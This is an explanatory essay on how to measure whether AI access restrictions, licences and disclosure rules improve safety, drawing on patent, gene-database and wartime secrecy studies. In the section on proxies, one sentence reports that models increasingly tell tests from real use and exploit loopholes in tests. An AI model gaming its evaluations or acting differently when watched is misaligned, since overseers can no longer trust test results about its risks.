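# How to Tell Whether Access Restrictions and Intellectual Property Rules Make AI Safer

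## What an evaluation of a safety rule has to show

Governments and developers set rules for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some rules restrict who can use a model or some of its functions. Others set conditions on how people use it, or require the developer to tell the public or an authority what it knows about the risks. Officials and companies often justify these rules on grounds of safety. Impact evaluation, a branch of social science, can test that justification by measuring what difference a rule made, rather than just what happened after it began. Economists and policy analysts have evaluated pollution laws and patents this way for decades, and most of the methods come from their work.

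An access restriction limits who may use a model, or which of its functions they may use. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models before release in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A safeguard that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens, whether for everyone or for all but vetted users, is an access restriction.

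Intellectual property rules give an owner a legal right to exclude others. A patent covers an invention for a limited term, copyright covers text and code, trade secret law covers information that the owner keeps confidential, and a licence sets the terms on which others may use the owner's property. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers needed to run it, under a licence that forbids listed uses such as weapons work. Lawyers call this a behavioural-use licence, and it uses a property right as a safety measure.

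A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, such as a statute requiring every large developer to publish its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

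The distinction matters for evaluation because the rules affect different people. Blocking a function affects the user, while a licence affects someone who may already have a copy of the model. A disclosure rule affects the developer, and it makes people outside the company safer only if the developer changes its conduct.

### From the rule to the harm

Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, describe regulation as a sequence: an agency adopts a rule, firms or individuals change their behaviour, and the change in behaviour improves the environment or public health. A claim that an AI rule improves safety depends on a similar sequence, with one more condition at the end. For a block on answers about pathogens it runs like this:

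1. The rule holds. The block works, and users do not get round it by rewording their questions.
2. Behaviour changes. A person who wanted the answers for an attack gives up or makes slower progress, instead of finding the same material in a textbook.
3. The hazard falls. Fewer people end up able to make the pathogen.
4. Harm falls. Fewer people fall ill or die than would have done otherwise.
5. No larger harm appears elsewhere.

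The last condition is easy to forget because the losses fall on people the rule did not target. A vaccine researcher may need answers that the developer has blocked. Academics who look for faults in models may lose the access they need. Some users will switch to a model whose developer is not covered by any rule and ask their dangerous questions there. If an evaluation counts only misuse of the restricted model, their switch will look like a success.

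The *Magenta Book*, the UK Government's central guidance on policy evaluation, asks departments to write out a sequence of this kind before they adopt a policy, with the assumption behind each step and the strength of the evidence for it. It also recommends listing every reason why a step might fail. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI rules, in which regulators would state how each harm arises, where they can intervene, and what evidence would separate rival explanations. The paper argues that otherwise a rule may act on something that merely accompanies the harm and leave the cause alone.

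Evidence that one step works is little evidence that the next one does. Williams (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, reviews a 2001 study by Sakakibara and Branstetter of a Japanese patent reform. In 1988 Japan strengthened its patents, chiefly by letting applicants put many claims into one application instead of a single claim. The number of claims per application jumped that year as companies responded. But stronger patents are meant to increase research, and Sakakibara and Branstetter found no discernible increase in research spending among 307 listed Japanese manufacturers. Looking only at applications would have made the reform seem successful. Studies of AI safeguards run the same risk when they measure only how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because a high refusal rate shows that the block works but not that the other four conditions are met.

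### Against what comparison

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Evaluators call the second the counterfactual. Bennear and Coglianese imagine a researcher who imposes a pollution rule on a county, records the result, then travels back in time and replays the same years without the rule. Since nobody can do this, the researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, usually from people or places that the rule did not affect. The *Magenta Book* allows an exception where nothing else could have changed the outcome, which is rarely the case for AI rules. For example, if engineers supply water to a village and its households then spend less time fetching it, no comparison village is necessary.

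Marginal risk applies the same idea to a model. It is the risk the model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Suppose that 20 novices in 100 can complete a laboratory step with textbooks and a search engine, and 26 can with a new model. The new model adds 6 successes per 100 novices. But if people can already download another model that brings the figure to 25, withholding the new one prevents only 1 success per 100.

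A comparison can mislead if the groups already differed beforehand, an error called selection bias. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of voluntary environmental programmes. Factories whose managers care about pollution are more likely to join, and they would have polluted less anyway. The same problem applies to the 12 companies that published risk plans in 2025, because a good safety record among them might reflect the kind of company that publishes rather than any effect of the plans. With access restrictions, the bias can run the other way. Developers restrict the models that worry them most, and those models may well attract more attempts at misuse than unrestricted ones, so a naive comparison would make the restriction look harmful.

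### Difference-in-differences

When the two groups differ from the start, evaluators often compare changes instead of levels. In a hypothetical example, country A adopts a rule restricting AI voice cloning and country B, which has the same population, does not. Police in both countries count frauds that involve a cloned voice.

| Frauds per million adults | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
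|---|---|---|
| Country A (adopts the rule) | 60 | 45 |
| Country B (no rule) | 40 | 35 |

Difference-in-differences uses the fraud rates before and after the rule in both countries. Fraud fell by 15 per million in A and by 5 in B, which had no rule, so the estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes, or 10 fewer frauds per million. Someone who compares only the year after the rule, with 45 in A and 35 in B, may conclude that the rule made things worse, while looking only at A would credit the rule with the whole fall of 15.

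The calculation rests on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the rule fraud in A would have changed by the same amount as in B, and so fallen from 60 to 55. The countries may start at different levels, but nobody can observe how fraud in A would have changed without the rule. Suppose that A's banks began to screen suspicious payments in the same year, and that this would have brought fraud down to 48 without the rule. The rule then achieved a reduction of only 3, and the estimate of 10 wrongly includes the 7 due to the banks. The estimate also depends on whether changes are compared as amounts or as proportions. Fraud in B fell by an eighth, and if fraud in A would also have fallen by an eighth, to 52.5, the rule's effect is 7.5.

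Migration between the groups distorts the comparison even more. Suppose the rule drives some fraudsters from A to B, adding 5 frauds per million there. Without the rule, B would have fallen to 30 and A, following the same path, to 50. The rule therefore prevented 5 frauds per million in A and caused 5 in B, for a net effect of zero. Difference-in-differences still reports a reduction of 10, twice the rule's effect in A alone, because the displaced frauds raised the rate in the comparison group.

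Bennear and Coglianese describe a case in which the simple comparison made a regulation look more effective than a closer analysis did. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated counties more strictly if they had too much sulphur dioxide in the air. Concentrations then fell faster in those counties than in the rest. The economist Michael Greenstone analysed nearly twenty years of data, adjusting for income, employment, population and other factors that might explain the decline. He also paired regulated counties with unregulated ones that had been about as likely to come under the stricter rules. He attributed to the regulation only a small decrease that he generally could not distinguish from chance.

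When the assumption looks doubtful, evaluators use other methods, such as instrumental variables, which rely on a near-random influence on who falls under a rule.

### Proxies

Researchers often cannot measure the harm that a safety rule is meant to reduce, so they measure a proxy instead. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of toxic chemicals. The harm is illness, but illness also depends on wind, water, age and prior health, so researchers measure emissions.

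A proxy is reliable when research has shown that it predicts the outcome. US drug regulators normally want evidence that a cancer drug prolongs life. For leukaemia, they have long accepted improvements in blood and bone marrow measures, because earlier work had found that these predict longer survival. Most proxies for AI harm, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, lack that kind of evidence. Tests may also miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

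A rule can also change a proxy directly, without changing what the proxy is meant to measure. Williams makes this objection to the use of patent counts in studies of patent law. Stronger patents give companies more reason to file for inventions they already have, so filings can rise without any additional research. The economist Josh Lerner avoided this problem in a 2009 study of major patent-law changes in 60 countries over 150 years. He counted the patents that residents of the reforming country filed in Britain, whose own law was comparatively stable. Filings inside the reforming countries rose after they strengthened protection, but their residents' filings in Britain did not. Similarly, a duty to report AI incidents will raise the number reported, whatever happens to the number that occur.

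### Chance, placebo tests and power

Any estimate from limited data is uncertain. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval for the voice-cloning rule ran from a reduction of 18 to a reduction of 2, the evidence would favour some benefit, but its size would be very uncertain.

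A placebo test runs the same analysis where no effect should exist. For the invented rule, an evaluator might repeat the calculation for payment frauds that involve no AI. If those also fell by about 10 more in A than in B, something other than the rule was reducing fraud in A, and the banks' screening would be a likely cause. A related check is whether fraud trends in the two countries were already diverging in the years before the rule.

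These checks can fail to find a problem simply because they are weak. *Nothing to see here?* (2018) describes how researchers usually test whether the violation of an assumption is zero and treat a failure to reject zero as evidence that the assumption holds. Suppose the placebo analysis finds an extra fall of 1 in country A, with an interval from a fall of 11 to a rise of 9. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a spurious fall of 10, which is the entire effect that the main analysis credited to the rule. A more useful test is whether the interval excludes every false effect large enough to matter.

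Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends heavily on how often the outcome occurs. Williams notes that trials of drugs for late-stage cancer can finish sooner than trials for early-stage cancer, because deaths accumulate faster and reveal a difference between the groups earlier. Effects on rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose that a type of serious AI accident happens independently four times a year on average, and that a rule halves the rate. Even without the rule, about one year in four would have two accidents or fewer. Under the customary standard, which allows a one-in-twenty chance of concluding that the rate fell when it didn't, only a year with no accidents would count as evidence of a drop. At the halved rate, such a year would occur about one time in seven, so a one-year study would fail to detect the rule's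 effect about six times in seven. For a catastrophe expected once in twenty years, about three decades in five would pass without one even if there were no rule.

### Why AI is a hard setting

The *Magenta Book* sets out when a comparison study is feasible. The policy and the system it acts on should be distinct and stable, and the effect should be large and appear quickly. Data should exist from before the policy started and for people it doesn't cover. A phased start or random allocation helps a great deal, while a simultaneous national launch makes a comparison much harder.

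Rules on AI fail to meet most of these conditions. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so even complete records on all of them make a small sample. A statute usually binds all of them on the same day, which leaves no unregulated developer of similar size to serve as a comparison, as country B did. Comparing countries is of limited help, because a model offered in one country often reaches users in many others, and a company may apply the strictest country's rule everywhere. Users can also reach services based abroad, which causes the same displacement that distorted the invented table.

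Evaluators also have little time, because developers replace their models within months and a restricted model may be gone before there is a year of data on it. The benefit of a restriction shrinks once somebody releases a comparable model without it, so a study that averages over the whole period will mix the time when the rule was useful with the time when it was redundant.

An evaluation also needs adequate records. Bengio and colleagues judge that cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Bennear and Coglianese found a worse problem in pollution policy, where much of the data exists only because a regulation requires it. Factories report toxic releases only if the reporting law covers them, and only for the years since it took effect, so researchers have no figures for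 earlier years or for other factories. A disclosure rule for AI developers would likewise fill only one of the table's four cells, the one for covered developers after the rule takes effect, unless somebody starts collecting data beforehand.

When there is no comparison group, the UK Government guidance suggests testing the steps through which the rule is supposed to work. The evaluator gathers evidence on whether each step happened, tries to rule out other explanations, and opens the reasoning to outside criticism. This seldom produces a single figure for the rule's effect. People disagree over whether it is enough to justify a rule, but it can at least show which steps did not happen.

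### What patents can teach, and what they cannot

Patent research is the largest body of evidence on what happens when the law lets an owner exclude others, and patent researchers have already faced several of the difficulties above. Research that a badly designed patent discourages, which Williams calls "missing" research, leaves no record, just as an accident prevented by a safety rule leaves none. Patent law also offers few comparisons, because almost every country gives every kind of invention a twenty-year term. National reforms are weak tests because companies invent for a world market, so if Austria lengthens its term from 17 years to 20, the incentive to do research hardly changes. Williams suggests this low statistical power as one possible reason why the Japanese study and Lerner's found so little.

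Her own solution, with Eric Budish and Benjamin Roin, was to look for cases where a uniform rule has uneven effects. Drug companies file patents at the time of discovery, and the term runs while they test the drug. A drug for early cancer needs longer trials because patients survive longer, so it has fewer years of protected sales. They found about 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer, of whom roughly 10% survive five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, of whom about 70% do. Because patient demand or scientific difficulty might explain the gap, they also examined leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept blood measures in place of survival and trials need not last longer when patients live longer. For these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, as expected if trial length was the cause. The design still could not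 separate the effect of the patent term from that of companies' impatience for returns.

For AI, the findings bear mainly on the last condition in the sequence. Follow-on innovation, meaning later research or products that build on an earlier invention, includes the work of outsiders who study a model's faults or use it to build defences, and patent studies can indicate how much of this work a right to exclude suppresses. They contain almost nothing on whether exclusion prevents misuse, because patents were not designed to do that. Even on innovation, they usually measure only research activity. Williams would like to see the effects traced through to prices and health. She attempted this with Budish and Roin, estimating that 890,000 life-years were lost among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, but describes the attempt as quite speculative.

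## Human gene patents and Celera's private database

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the order of its chemical bases, called its sequence, determines which proteins the body makes. Scientists who know the sequence can look for variants that cause disease, and then develop drugs and diagnostic tests. Around 2000, many companies applied for patents on genes to control this information. The American company Celera also kept its sequences in a private database, which others could use only if they accepted its contract.

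Williams (2013) estimated that Celera's contract reduced later research and product development on its genes by roughly 20 to 30%. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation. Economic models would treat the contract and the patents as nearly the same, since each lets an owner charge others for building on a gene.

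### Celera's contract

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the whole genome in three years. In 2001 it published an incomplete draft and stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft, so Celera's control of any gene lasted two years at most.

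Celera let anyone view the data on its website or order a free DVD, provided they agreed not to commercialise or redistribute the sequences. Academics could use the sequences for non-commercial research and publish the results. Commercial use required a negotiated licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Customers knew that the public project would soon release the same sequences, but they paid because, according to Celera's head, Craig Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

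For a time, Celera was the only source of sequences for 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Williams compared these with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each comparison gene. By 2009, laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the comparison genes.

Selection bias could explain part of this gap. The public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, and Celera's genes had attracted fewer papers even before anyone sequenced them. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the shortfall in publications shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, or about 15% of the average. The shortfall in diagnostic tests shrank to a little under a quarter of the average. The 20 to 30% figure is a rough summary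 of several outcomes, and the adjusted estimate for papers falls below it.

She then followed each gene over time, which controls for fixed differences between genes, such as medical importance. A gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera controlled it, a drop equal to about 45% of the yearly average. Publications rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed higher. If scientists had been holding back finished papers until the release, publications would have spiked and then declined, but she found no clear sign of this.

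She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not reliably predict its release year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists had linked a smaller share of the 2003 genes to a disease or other trait, and that gap remained in 2008. The data fit a simple account in which an extra year of Celera's control led to a year of lost research that scientists did not later make up.

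Celera's contract deterred academics even though it let them use the data for research. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others were doing research with commercial uses in mind. A company with a product idea had a different worry, because it had to describe the idea to Celera to get a licence, and Celera developed gene-based products itself and could have copied it.

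The estimates cover only research on Celera's genes. Scientists put off by the contract may have worked on other genes instead, which would inflate the estimates, as displaced fraudsters did in the voice-cloning example. The estimates also don't show that Celera's entry did harm overall. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers credit the competition. Celera may have sped up genome research in general while its contract slowed work on particular genes.

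### Linking a patent to later research

Researchers can rarely tell which later products build on a patented invention, because companies seldom publish their licences. Genes are an exception. Since the early 1990s, US patent applicants have listed DNA sequences in a standard format under a fixed label, so software can extract them and match them against a catalogue of human genes. Sampat and Williams give the example of an application that Myriad Genetics filed in 1995, which contains a sequence matching the gene BRCA1. Women with certain abnormal forms of BRCA1 or a related gene have a 38 to 87% lifetime risk of breast cancer, compared with about 12% for women generally.

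After identifying a gene, the researchers could look up later work on it in three databases. For BRCA1, a catalogue of studies linking genes to diseases and other traits held 181 papers on breast cancer. A commercial database of drugs in development listed 17 clinical trials focused on BRCA1 mutations, and a registry of genetic tests included the one Myriad sold. They counted trials instead of approved drugs because drugs based on gene sequences had barely begun to reach the market.

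They also needed to know which applications had failed. The US patent office did not publish unsuccessful applications until a 1999 law required it to publish most applications filed from 29 November 2000. The sample therefore starts on that date and contains 1,545 applications filed up to 2005 that claimed human genes. About a quarter of them had led to patents by 2010.

### Granted against refused applications

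Granted patents claimed about 30% of the 26,440 human genes in the data. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 13.6% of the patented genes and 6.2% of the rest. This difference does not show that patents encourage product development, because between 1970 and 1990, before companies obtained the patents, scientists were already publishing more about the genes that would later be patented. The publication gap was also widening, so difference-in-differences cannot isolate the effect of patents either.

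For a fairer comparison, Sampat and Williams kept only the genes that appeared in at least one application in their sample. Of these 15,524 genes, 4,858 appeared in a successful application and 10,666 only in unsuccessful ones. (The patent office never refuses an application for good, so an application fails when the applicant gives up after one or more rejections.) Before 2001 the two groups had almost the same record of clinical trials. Their publication records were also close, although the genes with only unsuccessful applications gained a slight lead in the 1990s.

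The estimated differences in papers and trials between patented and refused genes stayed near zero after the patent office granted the patents. The share of genes with a laboratory test was 0.9 percentage points lower for patented genes than for refused ones, against an average of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.0 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so a relative fall of up to about 17% in tests remains possible.

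Refused genes could still differ from patented ones in ways the earlier record does not capture. Examiners judge whether an invention is novel and useful, and a gene with a known use may well attract more research later. Sampat and Williams therefore looked for something that affected whether a gene was patented but had nothing to do with the gene itself.

### The examiner as an instrumental variable

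An instrumental variable affects who receives a treatment, in this case a patent, and has no other connection with the outcome. The assignment of patent examiners could be one, because some examiners grant patents more readily than others and applicants do not choose their examiner. In a hypothetical example, a patent office randomly assigns 2,000 applications, each claiming one gene, to either a strict examiner or a lenient one.

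| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patents granted | 200 | 600 |
| Later papers on the 1,000 genes | 2,000 | 1,900 |

The lenient examiner granted 400 more patents, and scientists published 100 fewer papers on that examiner's genes. If the extra patents explain the whole difference, each one reduced the number of papers by an average of 0.25 (100/400).

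A direct comparison of patented and unpatented genes can give the opposite result, because both examiners approved patents on the most promising genes, which would have attracted more papers anyway. Suppose that the 800 patented genes attracted 1,900 of the papers, about 2.4 each, and the 1,200 unpatented genes attracted 2,000, about 1.7 each. Patents would then seem to add about 0.7 papers per gene.

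The estimate of 0.25 is correct only under certain conditions:

- Chance decides which examiner gets which application. If a supervisor had sent the lenient examiner genes that would have attracted 100 more papers in any case, the true loss would be 200 papers over 400 patents, or 0.5 per patent.
- The examiners differ substantially. If the lenient examiner had granted 220 patents instead of 600, the calculation would divide the difference in papers by 20, and a small chance difference would produce a huge estimate.
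- The examiner affects later research only by granting or refusing the patent. A lenient examiner might also approve broader patents, which could discourage research on the 200 genes that the strict examiner would have approved too. The calculation would wrongly attribute that loss to the 400 extra patents.
- The lenient examiner approves everything that the strict one would have approved. Otherwise some genes lose a patent by going to the lenient examiner, and the difference in papers no longer measures the effect of gaining one.

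Even when all of these hold, the estimate applies only to the 400 borderline genes whose outcome depended on the examiner, not to genes that both examiners would have approved or both would have refused.

### What the examiner results show

The US patent office sends each application to one of about 300 specialist groups, where a supervisor gives it to an examiner. Some supervisors told researchers that they assigned applications by the last digit of the application number. In other groups, an examiner who is ready for more work gets the oldest application in their speciality. Sampat and Williams measured each examiner's leniency on a separate sample of about 14,000 applications, using decisions on non-human genes and comparing colleagues in the same group and year. An application whose examiner had a grant rate 10 percentage points higher was 8.8 percentage points more likely to be granted.

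Sampat and Williams could check only indirectly whether applications were randomly assigned to examiners. Applications that cover more countries or make more claims are usually more valuable, and these features helped to predict which ones succeeded. Lenient and strict examiners received applications with almost the same mix of these features. Other researchers have rejected random assignment for the patent office as a whole, because some examiners specialise in particular technologies. Sampat and Williams answer that the link between leniency and grants hardly changed when they compared only applications in the same narrow technology class. They cannot test whether examiners affect research in other ways, such as by approving broader patents or taking longer to decide.

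The table gives the estimated effect of a patent, in percentage points, on the share of genes with any later work of each kind. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Granted against refused | Examiner leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Any paper | −0.1 (−1.2 to +0.9); average 10.9% | −1.9 (−3.6 to −0.1); average 8.9% |
| Any clinical trial | −0.2 (−1.0 to +0.7); average 6.6% | −2.9 (−5.2 to −0.6); average 5.0% |
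| Diagnostic test | −0.9 (−2.0 to +0.2); average 12.0% | −1.4 (−3.8 to +1.0); average 9.2% |

All the estimates based on examiners are negative, and for papers and trials the intervals exclude zero. The estimated fall in the share of genes with a trial is more than half of the average. Sampat and Williams describe the magnitudes as small because they focus on the logarithm of one plus the number of papers or trials, where the examiner estimates exclude a fall of more than 9%. But most genes have no trials, so a large proportional fall in trials can produce only a small change in this measure. If a group of genes averages 0.1 trials each and loses half of them, one plus the average falls by less than 5%.

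They acknowledge that the examiner estimates are much less precise and cannot always rule out a 30% fall, about the size of the Celera effect. The estimates use 293,652 pairs of applications and genes, but the pairs come from only about 1,500 applications, so they contain much less information than 293,652 independent observations would. The conclusion that gene patents had no important effect rests mainly on comparing granted with refused applications. The examiner results support it less firmly than the authors imply.

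### Why the contract and the patents had different effects

Sampat and Williams think disclosure probably explains the difference. The patent office required applicants to list the exact sequence, and during the study period every sequence claimed in an application appeared in the open databases that geneticists used, whether or not the application succeeded. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of those databases. A scientist could find and analyse a patented gene without permission, but had to accept Celera's terms before seeing a Celera gene. Fewer scientists may therefore have looked at Celera's data and made discoveries that led to products.

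Their data cannot directly test this explanation. The patent office published the sequences in both granted and refused applications, so the sample has no patented genes with hidden sequences, and the comparison isolates the effect of the right to exclude.

The patents may also have been too narrow to stop anyone. In 1998 the head of biotechnology examination at the patent office wrote that a gene patent extended to any use of the gene, but other commentators argue that much later research did not infringe. Courts have ruled on very few of these patents. Licensing may have worked reasonably well too. The company that applied for the patent ran the clinical trial in only 0.1% of cases, so other companies were able to work on the genes. In 2001 the drug company Bristol Myers reportedly abandoned work on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of gene patents, but the report accompanied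 an agreement with another firm for a method that let Bristol Myers use such proteins without infringing.

*A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) describes other research that fits the disclosure account. Few academic biomedical researchers said that patents on research tools had restricted their work, and most did not know whether such patents existed. Physical materials caused more trouble, because researchers must get samples from their owners. Studies of easier access to research tools such as laboratory mice are also relevant.

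### When companies turn from patents to secrecy

If disclosure matters this much, the effect of refusing a patent depends on what the company does next. Celera had applied for patents on its sequences and mostly failed, probably because it did not know what the genes did and could not show that the sequences were useful. It then hired a well-known intellectual property lawyer, who designed the contract as the next best protection. Sampat and Williams suggest that the refusal may have left everyone worse off, since Celera probably earned less than it would have with patents and scientists did less research on its genes.

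They apply the same reasoning to the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling, which struck down some of Myriad's gene patents partly because such patents would "inhibit future innovation". The Court seems to have assumed that unpatented genes would be free for everyone to use, but a company may instead keep its data secret. After the Court ruled against patents on a diagnostic method in 2012, the law firm Goodwin Procter issued an alert calling for a renewed look at trade secrets as an alternative.

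The gene patent study could not measure a shift of this kind because it included only companies that had filed applications, almost all of which the patent office had published. A company that chose secrecy from the start would not appear in the data. Sampat reports some evidence from a 1994 survey of American industrial laboratories, which found that secrecy had gained more importance since the 1980s than any other way of protecting inventions. When companies explained why they had not patented an invention, nearly half of the main reasons were the disclosure a patent required or the ease with which rivals could invent around it.

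The economist Petra Moser found that at nineteenth-century world fairs, countries without patent laws contributed inventions mainly in industries where secrecy worked well. She also studied how chemical inventors moved from secrecy to patents as chemicals became easier to reverse-engineer after the periodic table appeared in 1869. Chemical invention then became less geographically concentrated, which suggests that the patents spread knowledge. In all these cases companies or inventors chose secrecy, but governments have imposed it in wartime.

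### Patents in other fields

Gene patents may be a poor guide to patents in general. In most fields, applicants have no standard format for reporting an invention, and patent lawyers have reasons to reveal as little as the law allows. Sampat cites a survey of nanotechnology researchers in which 64% had read a patent, but only 38% thought someone could reproduce the invention from reading one.

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) covers a much wider range of technologies, using 1,258 patents whose validity came before the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The court assigns judges at random, and some judges invalidate patents more often than others, so the judges serve as an instrumental variable, as the patent examiners did. Invalidation led later patents to cite the invalidated patent about 50% more often, and the effect was statistically significant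 from two to seven years after the decision.

Invalidating a patent ends its owner's right to exclude others, but the text stays public, so the result is evidence that a legal right can hold back later work even when the invention has been disclosed. Galasso and Schankerman found the effect in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The increase came entirely from patents owned by large companies, and small firms did the additional work. This may be because small firms find large owners harder to negotiate with, but the results do not prove it.

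Sampat and Williams point out that most of their gene patents belong to the drugs and medical category, where Galasso and Schankerman found no effect. This agrees with Sampat and Williams's own result. But Sampat's survey lists biotechnology and medical instruments among the affected fields, so the agreement depends on how one classifies genes.

Citations in later patents are also a proxy for the research that builds on an invention. They capture only part of that research, and inventors may become more willing to cite a patent once nobody can enforce it. Patents that reach an appeal court are also unusual, because somebody thought them worth a long and expensive dispute, so the 50% figure may overstate the effect of ordinary patents.

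Results can change even within a single field. In a 2007 study that Sampat describes, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern followed 340 articles in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*. About half described inventions that were later patented in the US, and citations to those articles fell by about 10% after the patent was granted. When Murray and Stern extended the study with Daniel Fehder to later years and a second journal, the overall effect became positive, and citations from private-sector researchers rose by 21%. Sampat concludes that the evidence is mixed. Most studies in the life sciences rule out a strong negative effect of patents on follow-on innovation, and elsewhere the effect varies with the type of invention, the field and who wants to build on the invention.

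### What carries over to AI models

Restricted access and a legal right to exclude can have different effects on AI research too. A company that offers a model only through its own service is in a position like Celera's, because outsiders need its agreement to study the model and cannot pass it on. An open-weight model under a restrictive licence is more like a patented gene, because anyone can obtain and examine the parameters but the licence limits what they may legally do. The gene studies suggest that offering a model only through a service would suppress more outside research than a restrictive licence would.

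That is a reasonable hypothesis for AI, but the evidence for it is indirect. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents did hold back follow-on work in computers and electronics, which are closer to AI than genes are. A licence on a downloadable model could therefore discourage research too, especially by small firms that cannot easily negotiate with a large developer. If a rule makes publishing models less attractive, some developers may also keep them private, as Celera did with its sequences, and an evaluator who studied only published models would miss this effect.

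These studies, like other patent research, did not measure safety outcomes. Losing 20 to 30% of outside research might be acceptable if the restriction prevented a serious attack, but it would be hard to justify if the lost research included work on defences and determined attackers got the same help elsewhere.

The examiner method could be useful for evaluating a restricted release. Suppose a developer randomly assigns many requests for access to a model to reviewers, some stricter than others. An evaluator could compare applicants assigned to lenient reviewers with those assigned to strict ones, counting both the defensive research they publish and any misuse that investigators trace to them. The developer would have to keep records of rejected applicants and follow them afterwards. Misuse by vetted applicants is likely to be rare, so the comparison would probably have too little statistical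 power to detect a change in it, though it might detect a change in research. The results would also apply only to borderline applicants, so they could not show what would happen if the developer opened the model to everyone.

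## Wartime secret patents and donated environmental patents

A patent owner publishes a description of the invention in return for the right to exclude others from using it. During the Second World War, the US government issued secrecy orders that denied thousands of inventors this right and blocked publication, to keep new technology from the enemy. In 2008, a group of large companies donated environmental patents so that anyone could use the inventions for free. The descriptions of these inventions were already public. The secrecy orders are more like withholding a dangerous AI capability, and the donated patents are more like sharing a protective one.

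### The orders

In July 1940 Congress authorised the patent office to keep an application secret, and to withhold the patent, if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". From 1941 an applicant who broke a secrecy order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Examiners sent defence-related applications to a special office, where technical staff from four agencies reviewed them. One agency's recommendation was enough for an order, and the applicant could not appeal.

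Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed the wartime patent secrecy programme from government archives. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications filed during the war. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies with both military and commercial uses. The government lifted most of the orders on 30 November 1945, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mainly on nuclear energy. Gross left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret for longer.

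### Long secrecy against short secrecy

Gross measured follow-on innovation by checking whether patents up to 1979 cited each wartime patent. He could not simply compare secret patents with the rest, because reviewers had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

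He used the mass release instead. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for only months. If secrecy discourages later work, patents filed early in the war should have done worst relative to similar patents from the same year. The table shows his estimates. The citation column covers only patents whose owners were outside the government's wartime research programme, and compares secret patents with those reviewers considered but left open.

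| Filing year | Extra years before grant, for secret patents | Gap in the chance of ever being cited (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 |

Among 1945 filings, the secret patents were more likely to be cited than the others, as expected if reviewers chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Among 1940 filings, they were less likely to be cited. The gap between secret and other patents differed by 12.9 percentage points between the two years, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 22. Overall, 86% of the patents in the comparison received at least one citation.

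Secrecy can explain this pattern only if the reviewers' standards stayed the same. If the reviewers had become choosier, the secret patents of 1945 would have been better inventions to begin with. They ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that they became less choosy, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate. But the share could also have risen because examiners sent them a better selection. Gross found that features that predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed stable for both secret and open patents.

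He also ran a placebo test on companies' citations of their own patents. A secrecy order should not affect these citations, because a company knows its own secrets, and he found no significant effect. But the test is weak, because only 11% of patents ever received such a citation. The estimated difference between 1945 and 1940 is 5 points, with an interval of about −10 to +20, which includes the main result of 12.9 points.

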